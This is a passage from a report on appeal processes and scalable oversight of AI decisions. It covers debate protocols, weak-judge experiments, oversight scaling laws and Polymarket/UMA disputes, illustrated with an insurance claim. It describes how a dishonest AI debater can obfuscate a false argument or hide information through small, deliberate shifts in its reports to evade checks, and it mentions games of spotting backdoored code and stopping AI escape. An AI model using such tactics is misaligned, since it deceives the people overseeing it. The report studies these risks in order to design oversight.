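With a million gates, Bob needs 20 bits to identify one. The judge then reads Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, which adds three bits for a total of 23. The paper also proves that debate needs to show the judge only a logarithmic number of bits for any problem it can decide efficiently. But these debaters again have unlimited computing power, and the bits come from a formal calculation, whereas one step in an argument about a kitchen floor could take a person an hour to judge.

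### A fixed amount of human judgement

A debater with unlimited computing power is a poor model of a real AI system, because a real system arguing the honest side might need far more computation than it has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this with doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater does little more work than it would take to solve the problem and still wins against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge does much less work than either debater.

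The theorems cover calculations that include questions for a person to answer, such as whether a study has a serious flaw. In this table, T is the number of steps in the calculation.

| Setting | Judge's own work | Human judgements needed | Honest side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| People always give the same answer, no cross-examination | Grows with the memory used, times log T | A fixed number | Always |
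| People always give the same answer, with cross-examination | Grows with the length of one question, times log T | A fixed number | Always |
| People's answers vary, with cross-examination | As above, plus an amount that grows with K² | Grows with K², but not with T | At least 60% of the time |

The first protocol is close to ordinary bisection. Alice states what the calculation looks like halfway through, and Bob chooses which half to dispute. In the second, Alice writes out the whole calculation and Bob points to a mistake. Repeating the third protocol and taking the majority result raises the honest side's chance of winning.

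K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to human opinion. If the share of people who would answer yes changes by at most one percentage point on each question, the probability of the final conclusion changes by less than K points. K can be as large as the number of steps, because many small changes can add up. The third theorem saves work only if K is much smaller than the square root of T.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate that theorem with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes a study for a methodological flaw and predicts that 75% of people would agree with her. If Bob disputes this, the judge puts the question to human raters. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

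A fixed number of judgements can still be very large. With K equal to 1, the published protocol requires nearly 20 million ratings of the disputed step. These constants were chosen for the proof, and the version checked in Lean uses different ones. A practical system would allow a wider margin of error. With 100 raters and a true figure of 75%, for example, the result would usually fall between about 66% and 84%. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for showing that the human work needn't grow with the length of the argument.

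Alice can also devise the plan herself, as long as she justifies it. But a person with enough time must be able to check the full written argument, and Alice and Bob must be able to predict human answers accurately. The theorems treat people's answers as the standard of truth, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are wrong about some questions.

### Obfuscated arguments

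Recursive debate, in which the two sides develop only the parts of an argument they dispute, is much more efficient than writing out the complete argument. But it has a serious weakness, which Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. A dishonest debater can make an obfuscated argument, which breaks a false claim into steps so that even an honest expert can't find the faulty step with reasonable effort.

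Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly show that the claim is false with a standard test. Alice defends it by dividing the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and saying that none of the ranges contains a factor. One of these ten statements is false, but to find out which one, Bob would have to factor the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. If he guesses, he probably picks a true statement. Alice then divides the range he picked into ten, and he has to guess again. Over six rounds, his chance of picking the false statement every time is one in a million.

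In an argument about judgement, someone may have good evidence against the conclusion without knowing which step is wrong. For example, an insurer's AI system could support a denial with a simulation of how moisture spread through the floor. The homeowner's expert might know from the plumber's report that the simulation must be wrong, but be unable to find the false assumption among hundreds. Bisection avoids this problem because an honest party can always find where the two sides differ by recomputing every state.

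This also happens outside theory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscated arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments on debate.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes who chooses the next part of the argument. Alice, now the prover, defends a claim, and Bob, the estimator, only gives probabilities.

1. Alice answers the original question, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim is true.
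2. Alice divides the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob estimates the probability that each subclaim is true, and how these probabilities depend on one another.
4. Alice chooses one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat the process with that subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice gains if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she is wrong. The larger the error, the more she gains. She also receives an initial reward that depends on how well her answer matches Bob's estimate. Rewards increase from round to round, so an honest Alice can recover from misleading estimates by Bob in early rounds.

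In the prime number example, Bob can say that the number is certainly not prime and that each range has a 10% chance of containing the factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't choose a range for which 10% is badly wrong. Alice gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw, because Bob no longer has to find it.

This also makes some honest arguments fail. Suppose Alice has a correct argument that depends on all ten of its steps, and she knows that each is true. Bob can pretend that exactly one step is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. By choosing one step, Alice can show only that Bob's estimate for it was ten percentage points too low, so the protocol can't distinguish her argument from an obfuscated one.

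Honest arguments therefore need to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most

ρ × ε.

The ten-step argument has a ρ of 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast it with the claim that most studies support a drug, in a case where two-thirds do. To reverse that conclusion, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the supporting ones, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

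The protocol needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. Without it, the protocol may reject a true claim, because an honest prover is sure of being able to win only if she has a stable argument and can answer all its subclaims correctly. A dishonest prover still can't rely on the protocol to accept a false claim, because Bob has an honest strategy that wins on average against any dishonest prover, whether or not her argument is stable, and needs only moderately more computation than she uses.

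The effect of this kind of safety on a ladder depends on which side has the burden of proof. If the insurer must prove that its denial was right, an unstable argument means the homeowner gets paid, but if the homeowner must prove that the denial was wrong, an unstable argument means it stands. A designer should therefore put the burden of proof on the side that would do more harm by winning wrongly.

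The bound on Bob's computation also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so dividing a claim into a hundred studies is impractical. The guarantee against dishonest provers holds only on average across many questions, which may be enough for training a model but is less reassuring to a person whose case is an exception. A corrected version of the paper appeared in July 2026 because the original definition of stability had led to an error in the main theorem.

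### Choosing subclaims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these limits. Alice again divides her claim into subclaims, but she also says which are true. If her argument is too sensitive to small errors, Bob can show this and win immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with more weight on those that matter most, and Alice must defend it in the next round. A person judges the last subclaim.

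Suppose Alice says that a claim is true because 66 of 99 published papers support it. If most of the papers don't support it, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so checking one of them at random has about a one in four chance of finding a false subclaim. If she says instead that 50 of the 99 support it, being wrong about a single paper would be enough to change the majority. Bob might have to check all 50 to find the error, so the rules let him reject the argument as too sensitive.

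If the argument has d levels and ρ measures its sensitivity, as before, Bob catches a false claim with a probability of at least

1 / ρ^d.

With a ρ of 4 and three levels, a single run of the debate has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. About 190 runs, each needing at most one human judgement, would catch it with 95% probability. Checking everything at the bottom of the argument would take 99 × 99 × 99, or about 970,000, judgements. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that can only ask people questions and record their answers can do substantially better.

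Honesty is now the best strategy for both sides in every individual case, whatever the other does, and Bob doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. However, the theory assumes that the human judges never make mistakes. An honest Alice must win all 190 runs, and if judges were wrong 1% of the time, she would lose at least one run in 85% of cases. A real system would have to ask several people about each failed subclaim, or allow a few failures. Even 190 human judgements would be too many for a $2,400 insurance claim, though they could be reasonable for approving a new model that will decide thousands of claims.

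### Honest debaters with hidden aims

All these protocols aim to produce the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can win honestly and still use the debate for another purpose. In their example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe. The debater has plenty of true evidence and picks the parts that suggest neglected maintenance, although nobody asked about the cause.

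They prove a mathematical version of this for doubly-efficient debate. Alice must report many probabilities, and the rules allow each to be slightly wrong, since honest estimates also vary. She can add a small amount Δ to every report if a hidden fact is true and subtract it if the fact is false. If Δ is small enough, her chance of winning hardly changes. But the information that the record reveals about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to

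Δ² × T,

where T is the number of steps, until it reaches a substantial share of everything there was to reveal. Halving the shift therefore hides it better in each report but requires about four times as many steps to communicate the same amount. Long debates, which these protocols were meant to make affordable, give the debater the most room.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge the average error over a window of recent reports. Averaging over 100 reports can reveal a shift about ten times smaller than checking one report can. Under their conditions, an honest Alice wins at least 60% of the time, while one who shifts her reports by a detectable amount wins less than 1% of the time. However, the judge has to check more reports, and the method detects only errors that lean in one direction. A debater could probably avoid detection by alternating between high and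 low reports in a pattern that the intended reader knows.

The work is theoretical and doesn't show that current models do this. But an AI system defending a denial could choose true evidence that also makes the homeowner look careless, which might influence the adjuster's view of the next claim. The insurer can reduce this risk by showing later reviewers only the ruling and the evidence for it, while keeping the full debate for auditors.

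### What each method requires

A denied insurance claim for a leak may involve several kinds of dispute. Bisection can settle whether the insurer added up the repair costs correctly, and TAO can settle whether it ran the promised model. Whether the leak was sudden is a question for debate, and the choice of protocol depends on how the two sides would argue it.

| Method | What the disputed decision must be like | What the last reviewer checks |
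|---|---|---|
| Bisection | A calculation that gives exactly the same result every time, with all its data available to the challenger | One step, by running it |
| TAO | The output of a neural network that the challenger can run, with known limits on rounding differences | One operator, by a theoretical limit or a committee vote |
| Recursive debate | A claim that divides into smaller ones, where an honest opponent can find the false part | One simple claim |
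| Doubly-efficient debate | A conclusion with a complete written argument that people could check given enough time, and that doesn't depend too heavily on small differences of opinion | One disputed step, possibly with many raters |
| Prover-estimator debate | A claim that divides into a few subclaims at a time, with a stable argument if it is true | One simple claim, compared with the estimator's probability |
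| Debate with randomly chosen subclaims | A claim with many pieces of supporting evidence, none of them decisive, and few levels of argument | One simple claim in each of many runs |

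## Choosing the final reviewer and keeping its rulings sound

However much the parties narrow a dispute, someone has to rule on what remains. Anyone deciding whether to challenge a decision has to predict that final ruling, whether or not it is correct. In Shavell's model, each lower reviewer also bases its decision on what the highest reviewer would decide.

A predictable error by the final reviewer does more harm than a random one. Suppose two panels are each wrong in 10% of cases. The erratic panel errs at random, while the biased panel errs only by rejecting every valid claim whose photographs show old stains, even if a pipe burst. A homeowner who stands to win $2,400 and risks a $500 bond needs a 17% chance of winning to break even. Anyone with a good claim has a 90% chance before the erratic panel and should appeal. A homeowner with a stained floor has no chance before the biased panel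 and should give up, even with a good claim.

The bias then spreads down the ladder. An adjuster who dislikes being overruled will start denying these claims too. An AI critic that loses points for failed challenges will stop disputing the denials, and an AI system that learns from the rulings will deny the claims at the outset. Eventually nobody appeals, and no errors of this kind appear in the ladder's records.

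### AI judges weaker than the parties

The final reviewer may understand a dispute less well than the parties do, especially if the parties are advanced AI systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier experiments on whether debate helps such a reviewer. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that it didn't help people answer hard reading questions. Teams led by Michael (2023) and Khan (2024) found that debate beat consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, when judges couldn't see the text. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found smaller gains when weak models judged stronger ones on other tasks, such as mathematics and coding. Some of these studies made the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy look worse than it might be in practice.

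Elasky and colleagues let the judge see everything and let each AI argue for what it believed. One model solved a problem and defended its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model, acting as judge, decided whether the solution was right. The tests used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The score was macro-F1, which averages performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last two columns show how often judges that reached correct verdicts had done their own checking.

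| Stronger model / judge | Gain from adding a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

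The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where critics helped, the judges' approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many right solutions as before. In the two pairs without a clear gain, the critic was no better than the unaided judge at spotting wrong solutions. These judges also tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. Both problems occurred in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

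In the successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's, so an operator could have got similar accuracy by adopting the critic's verdict. The reason to keep a judge is to protect against a dishonest critic, but Elasky and colleagues did not test that case.

Further rounds of argument made almost no difference, with judges reaching the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94–99% of cases. One written objection may therefore be enough for a final hearing, although a judge can check an objection to a program more easily than one about a kitchen floor.

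### When the experts agree

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a cooperative method called disagreement resolution, using 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. In debate, each model had to defend its original answer. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the point that divided them, and each could adopt the other's answer. A much weaker model then gave the final answer.

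| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after two separate explanations | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always accepting the stronger expert's answer | 64.6% |

Choosing between the two experts at random would have scored 50%, so debate gave these judges no useful guidance on which one to believe. Disagreement resolution did better, but on average it still scored lower than always trusting the stronger expert. It beat the stronger expert by about three points with the pair GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but scored about eight points lower with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

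The judge contributed little to these results. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. Jiang and colleagues call a false consensus an "agreement trap", and a judge that accepts nearly every shared answer can't be relied on to catch one. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate, so the best method depends on the judge's capability.

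Disagreement resolution also assumes that both experts want the right answer, which is unrealistic for a homeowner and an insurer with $2,400 at stake. It would suit a final reviewer that assigns two of its own models to work through the file.

### People who have seen the AI's answer

Human reviewers can be deferential too. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a language model answered difficult questions better than either did alone. On the factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have done well simply by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. That strategy stops working as oversight once the model knows nearly everything the person does.

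Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions. They were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to a model, but the model's answers were right 75% of the time. Half the participants first read arguments for both answers. This didn't significantly raise their overall accuracy, but it helped when the model was wrong.

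The second experiment gave people much more time. In it, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a checklist written by the model. Accuracy was 73% with the checklist and 74% without it. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Participants who were offered $15 for each correct answer showed the same pattern.

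A final reviewer who knows how every lower level ruled could show the same bias, which is another reason for reviewers to decide a file before reading the earlier rulings. In the published version, Recchia and colleagues caution that their results cover only simple methods and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

A small comparison group suggests that choosing the right person could matter more than giving them advice. Ten people answered the same 48 questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%.

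### How large a gap a reviewer can bridge

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a weaker AI can oversee a stronger one. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

chance that the weaker player wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400)).

A player rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. Skill at a particular oversight task can depend on general ability in a different way, so the researchers had many models play four games against each other and fitted lines to the results.

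| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Help a group of players find the secret enemy among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The debate figure is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. All four figures assume the best number of steps in nested oversight, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every step must succeed, so three steps that each work 90% of the time all succeed only 73% of the time. Extra steps help most when the task favours the overseer, and a single step is usually best when it favours the system trying to evade oversight.

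The games were simple, and the models were only playing the role of adversaries. Still, the estimates are a reason not to make a much weaker model the final reviewer and rely on procedure to compensate. In the debate game, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no more successful at misleading judges. This favours using a stronger judge, although Recchia and colleagues point out that the stronger judges may have done better because they knew more of the answers.

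An operator can also help a limited reviewer by replacing one demanding judgment with several small checks. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) calculate the risks when the reviewer sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose a false claim passes each check at most half the time, whatever the AI says, and a true claim passes at least 98% of the time. With five required checks, the reviewer accepts at most about 3% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. Requiring ten checks lowers those limits to about 0.1% and 82%, so adding checks protects better against false claims but rejects more true ones. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea only with AI reviewers, so an operator would have to measure how reliably its own staff perform the checks.

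### UMA and Polymarket

The most revealing real example of a bonded ladder with a contested final reviewer comes from Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events. Somebody has to decide which bets won, and Polymarket leaves many of these decisions to UMA, a blockchain system with its own tradable token. Polymarket describes the process to its users, and Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, explain the final vote:

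1. A user proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. Anyone can dispute it within two hours. If nobody does, the outcome stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
3. A dispute leads to a second proposal.
4. If somebody disputes that as well, UMA's token holders vote. People who have committed more tokens have more votes.

In one of the best-known disputes, users had traded over $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, which some users considered a suit and others didn't. The token holders ruled "No". Traders complained that a few large holders had too much power, but UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied that anyone had manipulated the vote.

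In August 2025, UMA limited who could propose outcomes (The Block, *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*, 2025). Catenaa's *UMA to Limit Polymarket Resolution Proposals to Whitelisted Users to Reduce Disputes* (2025) reported that there were 37 approved addresses and that anyone could still dispute a proposal. The limit could prevent careless proposals at the bottom of the ladder, but it didn't change the token holders' vote.

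Complaints about the vote continued in 2026. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal analysis that found some voters had money on the markets they were judging. In June, a $345 million market on peace between the United States and Iran depended on whether an interim agreement counted as a "permanent" end to hostilities. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reported that nine token holders controlled half the voting power.

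Another dispute that month shows how traders bet on a ruling. They were betting on whether the company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. The Defiant (2026) reported that the company sold 32 bitcoins before the deadline but didn't disclose the sale until 1 June. While a vote was pending, a share that would pay $1 if the ruling was "Yes" cost only 12 cents. Polymarket tells users that a market's detailed rules override its title, so "No" may have been defensible. Either way, traders who agreed on what had happened still had to guess how the token holders would read the rules.

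Voting by token holders relies on the idea that a bad ruling would damage confidence in UMA and lower the value of the voters' tokens. A voter with $1 million of tokens would lose $50,000 if a wrong ruling cut their value by 5%. That would do little to deter the voter if the same ruling would win them a $200,000 bet. More valuable tokens would strengthen the deterrent. Barring anyone with a bet from voting is a simpler protection, but it is hard to enforce when voters are anonymous.

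Polymarket says that only 0.2% of its contracts reach a UMA vote, according to Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*. But rare disputes can still involve a lot of money. By late October 2025, Wen and colleagues had counted 558 disputed events among about 140,000, and the disputed events had a total trading volume of $972 million. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the process "messy" and said that fixes were coming. Vigna (2026) reported in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* that a July 2026 lawsuit alleged the process is open to manipulation.

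In October 2026, Polymarket was testing a new version of its system that can take outcomes from interchangeable sources, according to *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets* (Smith, 2026). UMA will probably keep a role, because the security company OpenZeppelin has audited a program that connects the new version to UMA. The existing process was still running in early December. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) reported that a market about Bitcoin's anonymous creator had reached its final review after users challenged two "Yes" proposals.

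### Language models as arbitrators

Wen and colleagues asked whether language models could do the token holders' job. They gave five models 259 disputed markets that UMA had already settled and told the models to search only for information from before each ruling. Each model answered three times, and the researchers used its most common answer.

| Model | Agreement with UMA | Same answer all three times |
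|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

Agreement with UMA doesn't prove that a model was right, since users dispute some of UMA's own rulings. For example, a model that called Zelenskyy's outfit a suit would lose a point. The models may also have seen later information despite the instruction, and the study doesn't report how well a simple rule such as always answering "No" would have done. Still, the results suggest that a model could inexpensively produce a first ruling that UMA's voters would usually accept.

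The models couldn't predict which markets would end in a dispute. Wen and colleagues showed them the rules of 1,098 markets, half of them disputed. The best model was right 57% of the time and the worst 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from later events and conflicting reports. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment shows only that these models couldn't find the warning signs in the rules. An operator therefore shouldn't rely on a model's reading of the rules to decide which cases need a challenge window.

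Anyone with a copy of an AI arbitrator could predict its rulings, as with an AI moderator. Parties might then settle without a hearing, but they could also keep rewriting their arguments until the copy ruled in their favor. The operator can make this harder by keeping the exact model and prompt secret, or by letting a person reopen suspicious cases.

### Rulings that bind later cases

A final ruling can also serve as a precedent for later reviewers to follow in similar cases. Darmon and Reed (2026), in *Courts for AI Constitutions*, propose this for the documents, often called constitutions, in which AI companies describe how their models should behave. These documents contain vague phrases such as "overwhelming evidence". Under the proposal, users could flag a response for free, and an AI system would pick out cases that raise a new and widely relevant question. A court of five to seven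 full-time staff would choose which of these to hear, invite public comments, and publish its reasons. The company would use the rulings to train its next model, and current models could consult them.

Darmon and Reed contrast an AI court with the Oversight Board, which Meta created to hear appeals about posts on its platforms. The board decided fewer than 250 cases in five years, and each ruling applied only to nearly identical posts, so it affected very few of Meta's decisions. Darmon and Reed expect an AI court's rulings to reach further because a model can learn a general principle from a few well-explained examples.

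Suppose 1,000 claims a year depend on whether old stains rule out a sudden leak, and the correct answer is always that they don't. Without precedents, the insurer's AI system wrongly denies 200 of these claims. Twenty of those denials reach the final panel, which charges $2,000 per hearing and rules correctly 90% of the time. The panel corrects 18, leaving 182 errors at a cost of $40,000. If the insurer instead applies the panel's first ruling to every claim, it pays $2,000 for one hearing and has a 90% chance of no errors and a 10% chance of 1,000, for an average of 100. The precedent saves money and reduces the average number of errors, but it leads to far more errors if the first ruling is wrong.

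The insurer can reduce that danger by taking more care over rulings that will bind later cases. If it asked five panels and followed the majority, the chance of a wrong precedent would fall to about 0.9%, as long as the panels' errors were independent. The five hearings would cost $10,000, still much less than twenty separate appeals.

A wrong precedent can also go unnoticed, because people stop appealing when they expect to lose. The operator should let challengers contest the precedent directly, refund the bond of anyone who brings substantial new evidence, and occasionally have a fresh panel rehear the question. An error exposed by a rehearing after one month would have affected about 83 claims instead of 1,000. Until a ruling has survived such tests, having the AI system look it up is safer than training the system on it, because deleting a document is easier than reversing what a model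 has learned.

Darmon and Reed would initially staff their court with employees of the AI company, because the judges need technical knowledge and only the company can retrain the model. They suggest that outside members could join later. But with employees as judges, the company would choose and pay the people who judge its conduct. Outsiders with fixed terms could instead decide cases from the start, with company staff as technical advisers.

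### Person, panel or stronger model

The best final reviewer depends on what remains in dispute.

| Remaining dispute | Suitable final reviewer | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Facts missing from the file, such as what the plumber saw | A person who can investigate | Deference to earlier rulings |
| Unclear wording, a very large sum, or a ruling that will become a precedent | A panel whose members have no stake in the result | Shared bias |
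| Many small disputes that depend on careful reasoning from a complete file | A stronger model | Errors it shares with the models below |

A stronger model should make the final ruling only if the operator can test it on similar cases and undo its mistakes. Where European law gives someone a right to human intervention, a person must also be available to intervene. A weaker model is suitable only if it reliably checks the objections it receives. A panel's independence matters more than its size, since nine people who have bet on the outcome offer less protection than three who haven't.

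### Testing the reviewer on known cases

The test for comparing kinds of reviewer, which mixes known wrong rulings with correct ones, also works for choosing the final reviewer. The insurer could use 100 wrong denials and 100 correct ones from claims where a builder later opened the floor and found the cause of the leak. It should measure how often the candidate rules correctly on each group separately. If the candidate reverses 80 of the 100 wrong denials, its true rate of catching them is probably between about 71% and 87%.

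The insurer should also compare the candidate with simpler alternatives. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, for example, people would have done better by accepting every answer from the model. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking in advance whether the critic is more accurate than the judge working alone, and whether the judge checks what the critic tells it. To measure deference, the insurer can show some reviewers a file with a lower ruling for the homeowner and others the same file with a ruling against. If their decisions follow the lower ruling, they are not reviewing the case independently. The insurer can also test how easily the candidate is misled by having an AI argue for the wrong side.

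The pattern of errors matters as much as their number. Suppose a candidate gets 180 of the 200 cases right, but 15 of its 20 errors are among the 30 files with old stains. It gets half of those files wrong, but only 3% of the others. Parties would soon learn to exploit that weakness, so the insurer should correct it or send such files to another reviewer.

Some questions, such as whether an interim agreement counts as "permanent" peace, have no known answer to test rulings against. The operator can instead give the same cases to two separate panels and see how often the panels agree. If they often disagree, the operator should write a clearer rule before anyone's money depends on what it means.

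## Setting deadlines and withstanding delay and flooding

A good final reviewer doesn't help a homeowner who misses the appeal deadline or waits two years for a ruling. The operator must decide how long people have to challenge a decision, whether the decision takes effect in the meantime, and what to do when more challenges arrive than reviewers can handle.

### Choosing the challenge window

People need time to receive a decision, notice the error, collect evidence and file a challenge. Longer filing windows lead to more corrections, but each extra day usually adds fewer. Suppose 90 homeowners with wrong denials would challenge within 10 days, 150 within 30 days, 170 within 60 and 174 within 90, and all of them would win. Extending the window from 30 to 60 days corrects 20 more denials, worth $48,000 at $2,400 each. The next 30 days correct four more, worth $9,600. If every extra 30 days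 costs the insurer $15,000 in open files and reserves, the window should be 60 days.

The insurer can allow a long appeal window because the denial takes effect at once, so nobody has to wait for the window to close. If the insurer held every approved payment for 60 days while it looked for inflated claims, thousands of honest homeowners would wait two months for a new floor. It would do better to pay immediately and recover overpayments later.

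The time limit for an appeal should start when the homeowner receives both the decision and the reasons for it. The insurer should also reopen a case if evidence appears that nobody could have found in time, such as a burst pipe that a builder uncovers a year later.

### Why rollups wait about a week

On an optimistic rollup, people can't withdraw money to the main blockchain until the window closes and the result that includes their withdrawal is final. In October 2024, Arbitrum estimated that delaying every withdrawal from its rollup Arbitrum One by another week would cost users about $3.27 million, assuming the $3.4 billion held there could earn 5% a year elsewhere.

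The week-long challenge window mainly protects a rollup against an attacker who gains control of most of the computers that approve Ethereum's blocks. *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks*, from L2BEAT, a site that rates the security of rollups, says the biggest misconception about the window is that the two sides of a dispute need a week to make all their moves. The attacker could not take money from an ordinary Ethereum account, because moving it requires the owner's signature. But they could keep a challenger's messages off the blockchain until a false result became final, then use that result to empty the rollup. To stop them, Ethereum's users would have to switch to a new version of the blockchain that excluded the attacker. L2BEAT allows one day to detect the attack, five days to organise the switch and one day to complete the dispute.

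These estimates are rough. One commenter pointed out that Ethereum's DAO fork, an earlier emergency change, took nearly a month. Another suggested separating the time to open a challenge from the time to complete it, so that undisputed results could become final sooner. An insurer could similarly accept a one-line notice of appeal within 30 days and give the homeowner longer to send the evidence.

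An attacker might also spread the interference over many moves. Rollups often use a chess clock, which runs down a party's time only when it is that party's turn to move. If an honest challenger has seven days for 35 moves, delaying each move by about five hours uses up all seven days without any long interruption. A chess clock is still useful in an insurance appeal, because the homeowner loses no time when the insurer takes three weeks to answer a question.

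L2BEAT later reduced the minimum window from seven days to five for rollups in the middle of its three-stage scale (*Stage 1 update*). These rollups have a security council that can change their software immediately, so L2BEAT no longer requires them to withstand a takeover of Ethereum. The five days consist of one day to overcome bribery and four to recover from network failures. Rollups without such a council still need seven days.

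A second check can shorten the wait further. The rollup Base cut its window from seven days to five in June 2026 for results with a single proof, according to its *Overview*. The window is one day when a mathematical proof and a certificate from secure hardware both support a result. An insurer could likewise shorten the wait for payments that two separate checks have approved, but by less if both checks are language models, because they often make the same mistakes.

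### What it costs to silence a challenger

An attacker who doesn't control Ethereum can still bribe the people who assemble its blocks to leave out a challenger's messages. Berger, Felten and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, calculate how much money each side needs. The defender must get N messages onto the blockchain within T blocks and has a budget of D. For each block, the defender offers a payment for including the next message. The attacker, whose budget is A, sees the offer and can match it to keep the message out. The attacker can stop the defender from finishing in time only if

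A ≥ D × (T − N + 1) / N.

The defender's best plan is to offer D / N every time. The defender needs to succeed in only N of the blocks, so the attacker must match that offer in all but N − 1 of them.

A week contains about 50,000 blocks, and a dispute on Arbitrum One takes up to 60 messages from the honest side. With a one-week window, the defender needs about $12 million to withstand an attacker with $10 billion, which is roughly what a successful fraud could have stolen when Berger and colleagues wrote. By the same formula, the defender would need about $84 million with a one-day window.

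The defender's position may be better than this. About 2% of block producers choose transactions using Ethereum's default software, so an attacker has to fill the rest of the block with better-paying transactions to keep a message out. Allowing for these producers reduces the $12 million to $5.6 million. If around 20 producers could each put the message into a block, the defender would need less than $1 million. The calculation leaves out attackers who open several disputes at once and the part of Ethereum's fees that rises when blocks are full.

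A longer window protects the defender when the attacker has to pay for every attempt it blocks. But an insurer that runs its own appeals website can take it offline for free, so extending the window from 30 days to 60 does not protect homeowners from an insurer willing to do that. Homeowners need another way to file, such as by post or through a regulator, and any time when filing is impossible should not count toward the deadline.

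### What happens while an appeal is pending

A decision can take effect during an appeal, wait for the ruling, or take effect while somebody sets money aside to compensate the losing party. The choice depends on which mistake would do more harm in the meantime. If p is the probability that the decision is wrong, suspending it is better when

p × (daily harm from applying a wrong decision) > (1 − p) × (daily harm from suspending a correct one).

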